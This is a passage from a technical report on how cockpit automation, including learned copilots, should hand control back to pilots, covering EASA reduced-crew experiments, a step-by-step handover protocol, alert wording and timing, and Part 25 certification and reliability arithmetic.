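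Waiting for the captain could also cause problems. After the double hydraulic failure, the aircraft displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which took the aircraft further from the airports in Britain. Three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. By their calculations, the only suitable airport was London, about an hour further away. The researchers couldn't tell whether those crews had forgotten the reversers or left them out as a safety margin.

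Five of the nine captains acted before the 15 minutes were up in the medical scenario, and six did so in the hydraulic one. They entered data, calculated landing distances or joined in the decisions. Their impatience was understandable because they were wide awake, and several pilots called the fixed wait artificial. But it isn't safe to let pilots decide for themselves when they have recovered. Rutten and colleagues warn that people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia and may overestimate what they can do.

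The captains seemed to catch up quickly. On a questionnaire about awareness of the situation, scored from 4 to 70, the median for the captains in the first part of the hydraulic scenario was 46.9, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been flying throughout. Most captains said that the aircraft's status pages made it easy to understand the failures. But these were the pilots' own ratings, and a captain who has just come back may not know what they have missed. Some captains said they could see the state of the aircraft but not what their colleague had already done about it.

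### Why EASA's researchers would not call it equally safe

Rutten and colleagues found that nobody could yet show reduced-crew flying to be as safe as flying with two pilots. They gave three main reasons: available equipment could not detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague can, nothing adequately replaced the checks pilots make on each other's work, and it was unclear what a pilot could safely do just after waking.

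The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, because turbulence can strike without warning. Healthy people go a little over two hours between visits to the toilet on average, and the planned rest periods last two to two and a half hours. A pilot who can't wait has to leave the controls to a colleague who may have woken only minutes earlier. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought toilet breaks might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

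The finding means that the people who want reduced-crew flying have not yet supplied enough evidence for it. They should have to supply that evidence, because two-pilot airline flying already has a very good safety record, and the case for changing it should not depend on five or nine crews. The finding does not show that reduced-crew flying causes more accidents. Neither experiment included a comparison group with two pilots awake throughout, and Niedermeier and Buch warned against using their results to estimate how often the hazards would occur.

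*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations the project consulted, so they had a chance to influence the work. All three attended the project's last workshop, in January 2025, but the report does not record their response to the findings.

The strongest reply the manufacturers could make is that the researchers did not test their product. The crews flew existing cockpits with generic procedures, while the manufacturers propose new systems to detect incapacitation, reduce workload and bring a returning pilot up to date. Rutten and colleagues partly accept this, saying they could not estimate how well these systems would work because the manufacturers had not provided details. The lack of details also weakens the reply, because a manufacturer that believes its cockpit would solve these problems could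 publish the design and let independent researchers test it with sleeping crews.

The study was meant to inform EASA's rulemaking on reduced crews. The German aerospace centre, which ran the simulator experiments, planned to fund further work on sleep inertia itself. A separate European project called JARVIS has tested a digital assistant in a simulator, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. The researchers used eye tracking to see how pilots divided their attention, and studied their decisions, workload and situational awareness. The results were not yet available when the article appeared. They should help to show whether an assistant can replace some of a colleague's support, but helping a pilot who is already at work is different from handing over control.

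### AI advisers tested with pilots

Pilots tested the Stanford checklist assistant in a real aircraft, which makes this one of the more realistic tests of any AI adviser. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, each of the 24 test-pilot students flew two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without.

Having each pilot fly with and without the assistant is a good design because it compares pilots with themselves. But pilots improve with practice, and one scenario may be harder than the other. For a fair comparison, half the pilots should use the assistant first, and each scenario should appear equally often with and without it. Even then, a trial with 24 pilots would probably miss a small benefit. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the average gain would have to be about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual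 gains.

The researchers told FlightGlobal early in 2026 that they planned to publish the results in an academic paper. They do not appear to have done so by October, so there is no public evidence that the assistant reduces workload or improves diagnosis in flight. Favourable results would not settle how well pilots take over from an AI, because the assistant never flies the aircraft and its users were test-pilot students, who are probably better than most pilots at coping with unfamiliar equipment.

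*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes another adviser, which uses a language model to guide pilots through preflight tasks. The researchers interviewed two professional pilots of the Black Hawk military helicopter and 11 other licensed pilots. One pilot liked being told of a mistake immediately, without having to compare the dashboard with a paper checklist. Both Black Hawk pilots said that experienced pilots of that helicopter would not use the system in regular operations, though it could help novices in training. Pilots normally have time to stop and think during preflight preparation, but a tip window that helps a novice then could distract a pilot who is trying to control an aircraft.

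Other researchers have tested language models on emergencies without testing how pilots respond. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a model acts as pilot monitoring in a software cockpit, where it identifies faults and operates switches and other systems. The main score is a success rate that accounts for safety limits from aircraft handbooks as well as whether the model reached its goal. This is better than rewarding a model for reaching its goal dangerously. But a designer could not tell from even a perfect score whether a tired pilot could take over after the model had made a mistake.

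### Smoke and learned copilots remain untested

No published experiment appears to have tested how a pilot takes over from a learned copilot in real or simulated smoke. The A320 crews dealt with an engine fire, not a smoke-filled cockpit. The A350 crews had two hydraulic failures, but their instruments were reliable. Several of these crews suggested unreliable airspeed as a critical case to test, though they thought it very unlikely on that aircraft. NASA tested unreliable airspeed, but with conventional automation.

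The difficulties may also add up in ways that separate experiments can't reveal. A pilot who has just woken up might manage a familiar fire drill but fail if a mask made it hard to talk, smoke hid the displays and the software had been giving plausible but wrong information for several minutes. A learned copilot adds to the difficulty because the pilot may have to work out whether the software's last explanation was true before deciding how to fly.

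A simulator could test this combination without endangering anybody. After actually sleeping, pilots could take over from a copilot with a hidden fault while wearing working masks and goggles that blur their view. A comparison group would have two pilots awake throughout. The researchers should score the pilots' decisions as well as their speed, and not tell the pilots which failure to expect.

The main obstacle is the number of crews. Suppose that 10% of normal crews would make a serious error and that the handover raised this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual one-in-twenty standard, each group would need about:

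(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59 crews

That makes 118 crews in all. The A320 experiment offered travel and accommodation but no fee, and recruited five crews. The A350 experiment offered each pilot €500 plus travel expenses, and nine crews took part. An experiment large enough to give a clear answer would probably need airlines to release pilots for it as part of their paid work.

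## How to hand control to a pilot, step by step

Until somebody runs an experiment of that size, designers have to build a handover procedure from cockpit practice, accident reports and smaller trials. A reasonable order is:

1. Foresee the loss of automation.
2. Steady the aircraft and trim it, so that it flies on much as before if nobody touches the controls.
3. Alert the pilot.
4. Give the reason, the aircraft's condition, any doubtful instruments and the next urgent action.
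5. Check that the pilot can respond.
6. Obtain a positive acceptance.
7. Release the controls without a jolt.
8. Keep supporting functions running.
9. If nobody accepts, carry out a fallback.

This list is a synthesis, not a published standard. The evidence behind it comes almost entirely from rule-based automation.

### Foresee the loss of automation

Software can predict some autopilot losses from the checklist. If the next step in the smoke checklist will cut the autopilot's power, software with data on the aircraft's wiring can start a countdown. Other losses build up gradually, as when an autopilot needs more and more control movement to hold the wings level. A blocked probe may cause a loss without warning.

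An earlier warning gives the pilot more time but is more often unnecessary, and pilots who have sat through several needless countdowns will take the next one less seriously. This step fails if the autopilot disconnects without warning, or if it stays engaged at its limit without alerting the pilot, as happened on China Airlines Flight 006.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, propose a warning for losses that build up. It uses a measure called capacity for maneuver, which is the control movement still available. For each actuator (a device that moves a control surface):

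c = 1 − |u| ÷ u_max

Here u is the current command and u_max is the most the actuator can deliver. The value is 1 when the actuator is at neutral and 0 when it is at its limit. If there are several actuators, the overall value is the lowest of their individual values.

Applied to the control wheel on China Airlines 006, the measure would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 in 40 seconds and reached zero 33 seconds later. But the proposed trigger might have missed this decline. It fires when the reserve's rate of change is more than three standard deviations from its average in simulated flights. With the settings for the more severe fault in the experiment, the reserve would have to fall by about 0.086 per second, but on China Airlines 006 it fell by about 0.014 per second. A 747 would need its own settings, but designers should also add an alert for when the reserve drops below a fixed level,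 such as 0.25.

### Testing the capacity warning

Eraslan and colleagues tested the idea on 15 people, mostly students but including one airline pilot. Each sat at a laptop with a joystick and had to keep a blue ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving orange circle. An autopilot did this until the researchers made the simulated aircraft slower to respond. A sound then signaled the participant to take over, immediately, or when the capacity trigger fired, or late.

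| Alert after the fault | Reaction time | Tracking error | Jolt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.98 s | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 s (capacity trigger) | 0.99 s | 348 | 26 |
| 5.5 s | 1.07 s | 383 | 216 |
| Autopilot kept control | – | 478 | – |

The capacity trigger gave the lowest tracking error, though not significantly lower than an immediate alert. It also gave the best jolt score, which compares tracking error in the ten seconds before and after the fault.

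The jolt score is less informative than it looks because it covers the ten seconds after the fault, not after the handover. With the late alert, participants took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so most of the score reflects the failing autopilot. In a second test, with a milder fault and only three participants, the late takeover came 11 seconds after the fault, so the late-alert score includes no human control. Scores in that test were about the same for all three alert times.

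The autopilot that kept control had the most reserve capacity but followed the target worst, because it wasn't using the controls enough. The warning should therefore be based on both reserve capacity and whether the aircraft is following its intended path.

In a different version, the pilot supervises instead of taking over. Ten of the participants used a lever to set how strongly an autopilot on a simulated F-16 held back from its control limits. Holding back more made the autopilot follow its commands less closely. Two successive faults cut the effectiveness of the controls to 20% and then 15%. The autopilot, which adjusts its own settings by fixed equations, did better with this help than the autopilots that flew alone. It did better still with an estimate of the fault's severity. But the experiment supplied that estimate automatically, so the result doesn't show that a pilot could have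 made the estimate.

Supervision might suit a pilot who can hardly see the instruments but can still give a simple instruction, though it won't work once the autopilot has lost power.

Later in 2020, *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* presented a mathematical model of how pilots adapt their control of an aircraft and an experimental test of it. Designers could use such a model to simulate many handovers before recruiting any crews. It would help them predict how a pilot moves the stick, but not whether the pilot understands why the autopilot disengaged. Eraslan and colleagues called for a larger study with realistic simulators and pilots of varied experience.

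### Steady and trim the aircraft

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilots pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed the tail to bring it up. Federal Register (2004), the US government's journal of proposed and final rules, also lists high engine thrust and flap position among the causes. The accident led the FAA to set up a team on cockpit automation. According to Federal Register (1999), the team found that interactions between pilots and autopilots could put aircraft dangerously out of trim.

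Level flight is usually the easiest condition to take over, but during an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure, the automation should hold a steady descent instead. It should also trim the aircraft. Because trimming removes the pressure on the controls that might have alerted the pilot to a problem, the automation should show how much trim it has applied. If it can't trim one of the controls, such as the rudder, which the 747's autopilot couldn't move, it should tell the pilot which control to hold and in which direction.

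If this step fails, the aircraft will roll or pitch within a second or two of the release, or the pilot will have to push hard to keep it straight.

### Alert the pilot and explain what is happening

US rules for large aircraft require alerts to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do (FAA, 2022). A warning calls for an immediate response, while a caution allows a later one. A slow loss of control capacity could start as a caution, but an expected loss of the autopilot in 60 seconds should be a warning from the start, because the pilot has to begin preparing at once.

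The FAA considers alerts that combine sight, sound and touch more effective than separate coloured lights. Sound and touch matter most in smoke. However, many aircraft already shake the control column to warn of a stall, so a handover alert needs to feel clearly different.

A crowded display can also hide the handover message. Garmin's *System Alert Messages* describes a window that holds up to seven messages, grouped by urgency, with the newest at the top of each group. A fire that disables one system after another could push the handover message down the list, so it should have a reserved place on the screen. The alert hasn't worked if a pilot silences the tone and carries on with the checklist, or reads out messages in no clear order, as happened on Air France 447.

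The briefings in the EASA study are a useful model for the explanation. Before one pilot rests, the crew hold a transition briefing to review the aircraft's status, the flight ahead, the procedures for abnormal events and the situation they expect when the rest ends. When that pilot returns, the pilot flying reports the current status and what has happened, and the two agree who will do what. Rutten and colleagues want the first briefing to cover diversion airports and their weather in detail. EASA's existing guidance on cockpit naps calls for a briefing but doesn't specify its contents.

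If a pilot's rest is interrupted, the crew would hold the briefing only once the pilot flying had finished the urgent actions and the woken pilot was fully alert. Meanwhile, the woken pilot could read the aircraft's status pages and a summary of recent changes. Text messages from air traffic control would also help, because a pilot who was asleep when they arrived can read them later.

A full briefing of this kind takes too long when the autopilot is about to disconnect. The pilot first needs a handover message lasting a few seconds, and the briefing can follow once the aircraft is under control. If there is time, the message should start with the reason for the handover, so that the pilot is less likely to react to the wrong fault. If the autopilot has already disconnected, the message should start with what the pilot needs to do next.

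If the pilot asks what the aircraft is doing, or performs the drill for a different failure, the explanation was not good enough.

### Check the pilot and obtain an acceptance

*When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of car drivers, describes a takeover as a mental and physical process that takes time. A pilot's quick acceptance of control can therefore be misleading, as it was on Air France 447.

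Software could treat any movement of the stick as a response, which is fast, but a seizure can also move the stick. A pilot who repeats the next action aloud shows some understanding, but the intercom may not pick up the reply through a mask. A button press works in smoke, though a pilot can press a button out of habit. The best choice is probably to require two simple actions. The pilot first presses a button to answer the alert, then, after the message, puts a hand on the stick and presses a different button to accept control. If the pilot answers the alert but doesn't accept, the software should repeat only the next action.

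In an Airbus, either pilot can take sole control by holding down the red button on their sidestick, which also disconnects the autopilot. A voice announces "priority left" or "priority right", and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control. Holding the button for about 40 seconds locks out the other stick until either pilot presses their red button again. If both pilots move their sticks and neither has priority, the computer adds the two commands together, and a voice warns of "dual input".

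Sidestick priority settles conflicting commands without the pilots having to agree, so one pilot can take control back without telling the other, as happened on Air France 447. After a handover, an AI copilot that can move the controls should never add its own commands to the pilot's or take control back without telling the pilot. Conflicting inputs are a clear sign that the pilot's acceptance of control failed, as is a stick that nobody moves while the aircraft drifts off its path.

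### Release the controls and keep helping

The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the US rule on autopilots, allows engaging the system or switching its mode to cause only a minor transient, a disturbance well within the crew's ability to handle. If the autopilot disconnects in rare or abnormal conditions, the rule allows a significant transient, which may injure people but must not require exceptional skill to correct. The handover can therefore be rougher in an emergency, when the pilot may be least ready for it. Designers should aim for a minor transient whenever there is time to trim the aircraft.

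The software can release the controls at once or reduce its commands over several seconds. A gradual release is smoother, but during it neither the pilot nor the software has full control, and the pilot can't easily tell how much the software is still doing. A single, announced release from a trimmed aircraft is easier to understand. If the aircraft rolls sharply or the pilot has to make a large correction, the release went badly.

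A handover design should state which functions will continue when the autopilot disconnects. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) similarly covers autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust together, along with their interactions with trim. Navigation, radio tuning and checklists can usually stay on. Functions that depend on doubtful data should switch off and stay off until the pilot restores them, because the flight directors on Air France 447 kept coming back on with bad guidance.

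Software can also limit the damage if the pilot overreacts. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter that adjusts a pilot's commands to keep an aircraft within set safety limits. In September 2024, the filter completed all 14 test points on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. Such a filter could stay on after the autopilot disconnects. But it relies on data about the aircraft's state, so false speed readings could cause it to alter a correct command. The pilot also needs to know whether the filter is working.

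Pilots also need help with calculations. Rutten and colleagues note that crews in the A350 experiment could have had a lower workload and less room for error if the aircraft had sent the effects of the failure directly to the tablet they used for performance calculations.

### If nobody accepts

If the pilot doesn't respond and the automation is still working, it should keep flying, as a human pilot does when a colleague doesn't answer "you have control". Some cars stop safely if the driver is inactive, according to Rutten and colleagues, but an aircraft has to stay in the air until it can land. A system like Emergency Autoland could eventually divert and land. Without such a system, the automation has to hold a safe path and call someone else.

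Airliners with a crew rest area already have a horn and a handset for calling a resting pilot. The horn sounds automatically if the aircraft detects a fire or a rapid loss of pressure. Rutten and colleagues suggest that if the pilot flying is unconscious, a voice or a special tone should give the reason for the call, although a pilot who has just woken up may not take it in. On reaching the cockpit, the pilot should first check whether the aircraft is in a safe state. If it is, the pilot should then make sure the unconscious colleague can't obstruct the controls.

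Cabin crew may help, but they need to know that the returning pilot could still be groggy. Otherwise it may be unclear who is in charge. EASA's 20-minute recovery time for cockpit naps means the automation may have to fly for at least that long before a pilot is fit to accept control.

When the next step of the smoke checklist would cut the autopilot's power, the crew can switch to an autopilot with a separate supply or postpone the step. Either is a better fallback than calling a sleeping colleague. A display next to the selector could show "NO PILOT HAS ACCEPTED". Postponing is risky because the fire may be on the circuit the step would switch off, so the delay should be only long enough for one more attempt to hand over control. If that also fails and the power must be cut, the automation can only leave the aircraft trimmed and keep sounding the alarm.

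A false acceptance is harder to catch. The software may have released the controls because someone brushed a button. If the aircraft then leaves its path and nobody moves the stick, an autopilot that still has power should announce that it is taking back control and do so.

### Sixty seconds in smoke

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on cars, distinguishes the time a person has to take over from the time they need. The same distinction works for aircraft. In a hypothetical example, a pilot is flying on autopilot, smoke has appeared, and an isolation step will cut the autopilot's power in 60 seconds.

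| Step | Assumed time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 s | 57 s |
| Mask and communication check | 15 s | 42 s |
| Handover message | 15 s | 27 s |
| Orientation | 10 s | 17 s |
| Acceptance | 7 s | 10 s |

The steps take 50 seconds, and the pilot's reply to the communication check also shows that they can respond. If the autopilot releases the controls as soon as the pilot accepts, the last ten seconds become a trial period in which the autopilot still has power and can take back control if something goes wrong.

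Measured times can replace some of these assumptions. On UPS 6, the pilots heard the alarm and agreed who would fly within eight seconds, which covers both the alert and the acceptance. On Air France 447, the crew took 11 seconds to say that they had lost the speeds, a rough measure of orientation. With these figures, the total is:

8 + 15 + 15 + 11 = 49 seconds

That leaves 11 seconds, almost the same as before. The similarity is partly luck, because the UPS pilots hadn't yet put on their masks and the Air France crew had noticed their problem without understanding it. Using the one-second reactions from the laptop experiment would shorten the acceptance time further, but those participants were sitting with a joystick and waiting for a sound. The times for the mask check and the message are still assumptions.

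If the pilot misses the message and needs to hear it again, the handover will take 65 seconds, which is five seconds too long. The simplest remedy is to put on masks and test the intercom at the first sign of smoke. That saves 15 seconds, so the software can repeat the message once with ten seconds to spare.

### If the power fails at once

Suppose the fire cuts the autopilot's power without warning. If the crew had prepared nothing, they would go through the same 50 seconds of steps with nobody flying. Indonesia AirAsia 8501 reached a bank of 54 degrees nine seconds after its autopilot disconnected. Most of the steps therefore have to happen before the power fails, and some have to be dropped.

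| Step | With no notice |
|---|---|
| Steady and trim | The automation keeps the aircraft in trim from the first report of smoke |
| Alert | Still takes 3 s, and needs its own power supply |
| Mask and communication check | Completed at the first sign of smoke |
| Handover message | Only the next action is spoken; the rest is already on a separately powered display |
| Orientation | The pilot has been checking the standby instruments and completes the picture while flying |
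| Acceptance | The crew have agreed who will take over; that pilot says "I have control" afterwards |
| Gradual release and fallback | Dropped, unless a second autopilot has separate power |

With these preparations, the pilot could have a hand on the stick about four seconds after the failure, allowing three for the alert and one for the reaction. This best case assumes the pilot isn't reaching for an overhead switch, so a crew of two should avoid having both pilots work on the checklist. A pilot alone under eMCO would have to keep returning to the instruments between steps.

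### What the messages could say

In the 60-second example, the message begins when 42 seconds remain. The voice could say:

> "The autopilot will turn off in forty seconds because the smoke checklist cuts its power. The aircraft is level and trimmed. The left displays will fail. Use the standby instruments and keep the wings level. Press to accept."

Saying this takes around 11 seconds at a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. The limit is 15 seconds, so the pilot has about 4 seconds left to react.

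For disagreeing airspeeds, suppose that the automation has lost too much data to continue and has already disconnected. The next action then comes first:

> "You have control. Hold pitch three degrees, thrust eighty-five percent. Airspeeds unreliable. Autopilot off."

The pitch and thrust are examples. The software would have to take the real values from the aircraft's own table for its weight, altitude and flap setting. A display would show the same information in a fixed order, so that a pilot who can see only part of it knows where to look:

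| Line | Smoke | Disagreeing airspeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AUTOPILOT OFF IN 40 (counting down) | AUTOPILOT OFF: YOU HAVE CONTROL |
| Reason | SMOKE CHECKLIST CUTS POWER | AIRSPEEDS DISAGREE |
| Condition | LEVEL, IN TRIM | LEVEL, IN TRIM |
| Doubtful instruments | LEFT DISPLAYS WILL FAIL | ALL AIRSPEEDS |
| Next action | WINGS LEVEL ON STANDBY | PITCH 3° UP, THRUST 85% |
| Reply | PRESS TO ACCEPT | PRESS TO CONFIRM |

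The voice should also tell the pilot when the airspeeds agree again. US rules require an alert to disappear when the problem is over, but a pilot who is busy flying may not notice that the message has disappeared. The voice should wait until the airspeeds have agreed for some time and also match an independent estimate, because two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed.

### Is there time for all this?

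Many pilots would object that a nine-step protocol is too long for an emergency. They learn to fly the aircraft first and talk later, and 15 seconds of speech could delay an urgent correction.

In the most urgent cases, such as an autopilot disconnecting just above the ground, the pilot needs one phrase and no briefing. That phrase should be like the time-critical warnings that the US Department of Transportation (2013) describes, such as those for windshear and approaching terrain. These warnings have their own voice or tone, and the crew can understand them without looking at anything else.

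Drivers in car studies also get very little time to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car alerted its driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. The drivers were busy with a memory task and had been told to drop it as soon as the alert came. Pilots may need longer because they may first have to put on an oxygen mask or work out which airspeed indicator is wrong. Dropping an isolation procedure halfway through may also leave a system switched off, so the display should keep the pilot's place in the checklist.

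In the accidents, there was often time for an explanation. The captain of China Airlines 006 could have had more than a minute and a half of warning. On Air France 447, the airspeed message above would have taken about six seconds and pointed the crew to the procedure they never found. A short explanation is worth giving if it saves more time than it takes, and on that flight it very probably would have.

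The protocol should be shorter when there is less time. The software can leave out the flight's history first, then the aircraft's general condition, then the reason for the handover, but it should always keep the alert and the next action. It should never hold on to the controls to finish a message. If a pilot takes over mid-sentence, the automation should release the controls at once and give the rest of the message while the pilot flies.

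## Certifying a system that takes and returns control

An airline cannot use a handover system, even one that works well in a simulator, until an aviation authority has approved the equipment. The applicant has to show that its design meets the airworthiness rules, which for large aircraft are Part 25 in the United States and CS-25 in Europe. The two share most of their paragraph numbers. Regulators wrote both sets of rules for conventional, rule-based automation, and learned systems fit them badly.

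### What an applicant has to show for a large aircraft

The FAA's rule on autopilots and automatic thrust is *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*. Each pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot with a control on the control wheel and the autothrust with a control on the thrust levers. The applicant must also assess what would happen if either system stayed engaged after a pilot tried to disconnect it. When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a warning they can see and hear. The system must also display its current mode, any mode it is waiting to enter and any change it makes by itself. The position of a switch does not count as an indication, because a switch can still point to "on" after the system has disconnected.

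After the Nagoya crash, in which the pilots and the autopilot worked against each other, regulators also wanted autopilots to give way to a pilot who pushes hard on the controls. *SE032*, a list of design aims for automatic flight, includes this aim and also says that an autopilot's internal monitoring should not disconnect it while it is properly correcting a deviation. The two aims can conflict. On Lufthansa Flight 1140, the co-pilot pushed a rudder pedal with great force during a seizure, and fortunately the autopilot stayed on. An applicant has to decide how much force, on which control and for how long, counts as a pilot taking over.

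Under paragraph 25.1309, which covers system safety, the applicant lists the ways each function could fail, classifies each failure by its worst likely effect, and shows that the failure is rare enough for its class. Major failures should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones once in 10 million and catastrophic ones once in a billion. Rutten and colleagues point out that a catastrophic outcome must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely. The classes below are illustrative judgements for a system that takes and returns control.

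| Failure | Possible class |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnects in level cruise with a clear warning, and two pilots are awake | Minor or major |
| It disconnects without a warning while one pilot is resting | Hazardous or catastrophic |
| It takes control just above the runway and nobody can cancel it | Catastrophic |

These classes depend on what the crew can do. Rutten and colleagues list four conditions for a successful response: the crew recognise the failure, interpret it correctly, work out a plan and have time to carry it out. Designers usually assume these conditions hold and confirm them in tests. If the only pilot at the controls is unconscious, the aircraft's systems have to meet all four until somebody else can take over.

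Paragraph 25.1302 covers crew error. It requires equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also allow a skilled crew to manage foreseeable mistakes in using it. Neogi and colleagues observe that these requirements treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilots, who are responsible for its safe operation. This leaves a gap for a system meant to fly when no pilot is fit to take that responsibility.

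Paragraph 25.1322 covers alerts. It requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, and the design to limit the effects of false and unnecessary alerts. The guidance listed in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* also covers alert inhibits, which hold back less important messages at busy moments. A handover alert would be useless in smoke if a fire warning could hold it back, so the applicant should show which alerts can do so.

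### How quickly a pilot is supposed to react

Under paragraph 25.1329, an applicant may assume that the pilot starts to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time". Guidance on autopilot testing has traditionally allowed three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second in turns and low approaches, when pilots should be paying closer attention. These times are measured from when the pilot recognises the malfunction, which may be long after it began.

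This starting point favors the designer. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006 did not notice that his aircraft was banking until he disconnected the autopilot, so under this convention his three seconds would not have started until then. Three seconds can also be optimistic once a failure is obvious. On Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, neither pilot moved a sidestick for nine seconds, and the aircraft banked to 54 degrees. At the same average rate of roll, a pilot who reacted in three seconds would have faced a bank of about 18 degrees. EASA's 20-minute recovery time for a pilot woken from a rest is 400 times the three-second allowance.

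Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on similar assumptions, allowing pilots about four seconds to recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement without the alerts that a failed angle-of-attack sensor would also set off. It recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a crew would face at once.

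The SAE committees that took up the problem have started with the hazard assessment, in which analysts write down how they expect a crew to respond to each failure. According to Neogi and colleagues, specialists may need to test those expectations with pilots in simulators if past experience is a poor guide. Neither SAE nor the FAA appears to have published a replacement for the three-second figure. Until one of them does, an applicant would do better to measure pilots' response times with all the alerts sounding and design for the slowest pilots in the sample.

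### Where the rules for small aircraft differ

The FAA's old rule for small aircraft, *14 C.F.R. § 23.1329 Automatic pilot system*, let designers choose between an autopilot that the pilots could disconnect quickly and one that a single pilot could physically overpower. The FAA has since rewritten Part 23, its rules for small aircraft, around broader safety objectives. Paragraph 23.2600 is now the counterpart to the large-aircraft rule on crew error.

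Reliability limits also vary with the size and type of aircraft. FAA guidance has allowed one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours for the simplest piston singles, and one in a billion for the largest aircraft under Part 23. The guidance is more lenient for light aircraft because they carry few people and because owners would be less likely to install safety equipment if it were expensive. A system approved for a light aircraft may therefore have to be a thousand times more reliable before it can be used on an airliner.

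### Why an emergency-only system can be less reliable

The case for approving an emergency-only landing system at lower reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system rests on what would happen without it. The airliner's system is used on ordinary flights with healthy pilots, so every dangerous failure adds a new risk. An emergency-only system lands an aircraft that would otherwise probably crash, so even if it failed one time in ten, it would save nine aircraft out of ten.

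The arithmetic looks good too. Suppose that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated 4.5 times in 10 million flight hours, the upper medical rate used earlier, and that the system fails in one emergency out of 1,000. The chance of losing both in a given hour is:

(4.5 ÷ 10,000,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 4.5 in 10 billion

That is less than half the limit for catastrophic failures on large aircraft, even though the system fails a million times more often per use than the limit seems to allow.

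The result depends on people using the system only when the pilot is incapacitated. Suppose that conscious pilots also rely on it, as the crew of the King Air did over Colorado, in emergencies that arise once in 100,000 hours:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 100 million

This rate is ten times the limit, although the equipment has not changed. It would fall back to one in a billion if conscious pilots noticed nine out of ten failures and took over. But approval would then depend on the pilots' ability to supervise the system, and the manufacturer would have to support that ability with training, displays and a manual that lists the system's limits. Even if the flight manual restricts the system to incapacitation, pilots will use whatever seems safest in an emergency, so regulators should base the calculation on the use they expect.

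To show the failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would also need about 3,000 successful landings in a row, in conditions that resemble real emergencies. Simulation can supply most of them. Emergency Autoland has only one success in a real emergency so far. That is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so it adds very little to the manufacturer's test results.

### Why smoke breaks the calculation

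Multiplying the probability of pilot incapacitation by the probability of system failure is valid only if the incapacitation does not make a system failure more likely. This condition holds for a heart attack, which has no effect on the wiring, but not for a fire, which can blind the pilot and burn through the autopilot's power supply within a few minutes. For a fire, the second factor has to be the probability that the system fails given a fire.

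Suppose that a fire disables the pilot once in 10 million flight hours, and that half of those fires also disable the system.

| Emergency | How often it arises (per flight hour) | Chance that the system also fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical incapacitation | 4.5 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 in 10 billion |
| Fire, treated as independent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
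| Fire, with a shared cause | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 million |

The shared cause makes losing both pilot and system 500 times more likely. In this example, fire causes less than a fifth of all incapacitations but over 99% of these double losses. A manufacturer might therefore reduce the total much more by moving a cable away from the cockpit ceiling than by making its software ten times more reliable, which would hardly change it.

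To find such links, safety engineers check which systems run side by side in each zone of the aircraft, trace everything that each outside threat, such as fire or a bird strike, could damage, and look for equipment that shares software, power or a maintenance procedure. For a takeover system, the analysis should also cover the pilot's oxygen supply, which failed on UPS Flight 6, and any step of the smoke checklist that cuts the system's power.

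### Unwanted activation is a separate hazard

The emergency-only argument covers the risk that the system fails when somebody needs it, but not the risk that it takes control on a normal flight. The low rate of pilot incapacitation does not reduce that second risk.

At altitude, the pilot usually has time to cancel. With one false activation per 100,000 hours, a healthy pilot who fails to cancel one time in 100, and one crash in 1,000 unneeded landings, the risk is only 1 in 10 billion per hour. Near the ground the numbers are much less comfortable. Suppose that each flight lasts an hour and that for one minute of it the aircraft is too low for the pilot to recover easily. If one false activation in ten during that minute ends in a crash, the rate is:

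(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 60) × (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 1 in 60 million

That is about 17 times the limit for a large aircraft. A designer could block automatic activation during that minute, but the system would then not help a lone pilot who collapsed on final approach. On an aircraft with a second pilot at the controls, blocking activation is the better choice.

Manufacturers can also hold different parts of the system to different standards. Engineers assign software and complex electronics one of five design assurance levels based on how serious a failure would be, and higher levels require more evidence. The software that plans and flies the emergency landing may be able to justify a lower level, but the software that decides to take control and the circuit that lets the pilot cancel need a higher one. Those two should also be separate enough that a single fault cannot both start the automation and block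 the cancel button.

### Why testing and code review do not suffice for learned systems

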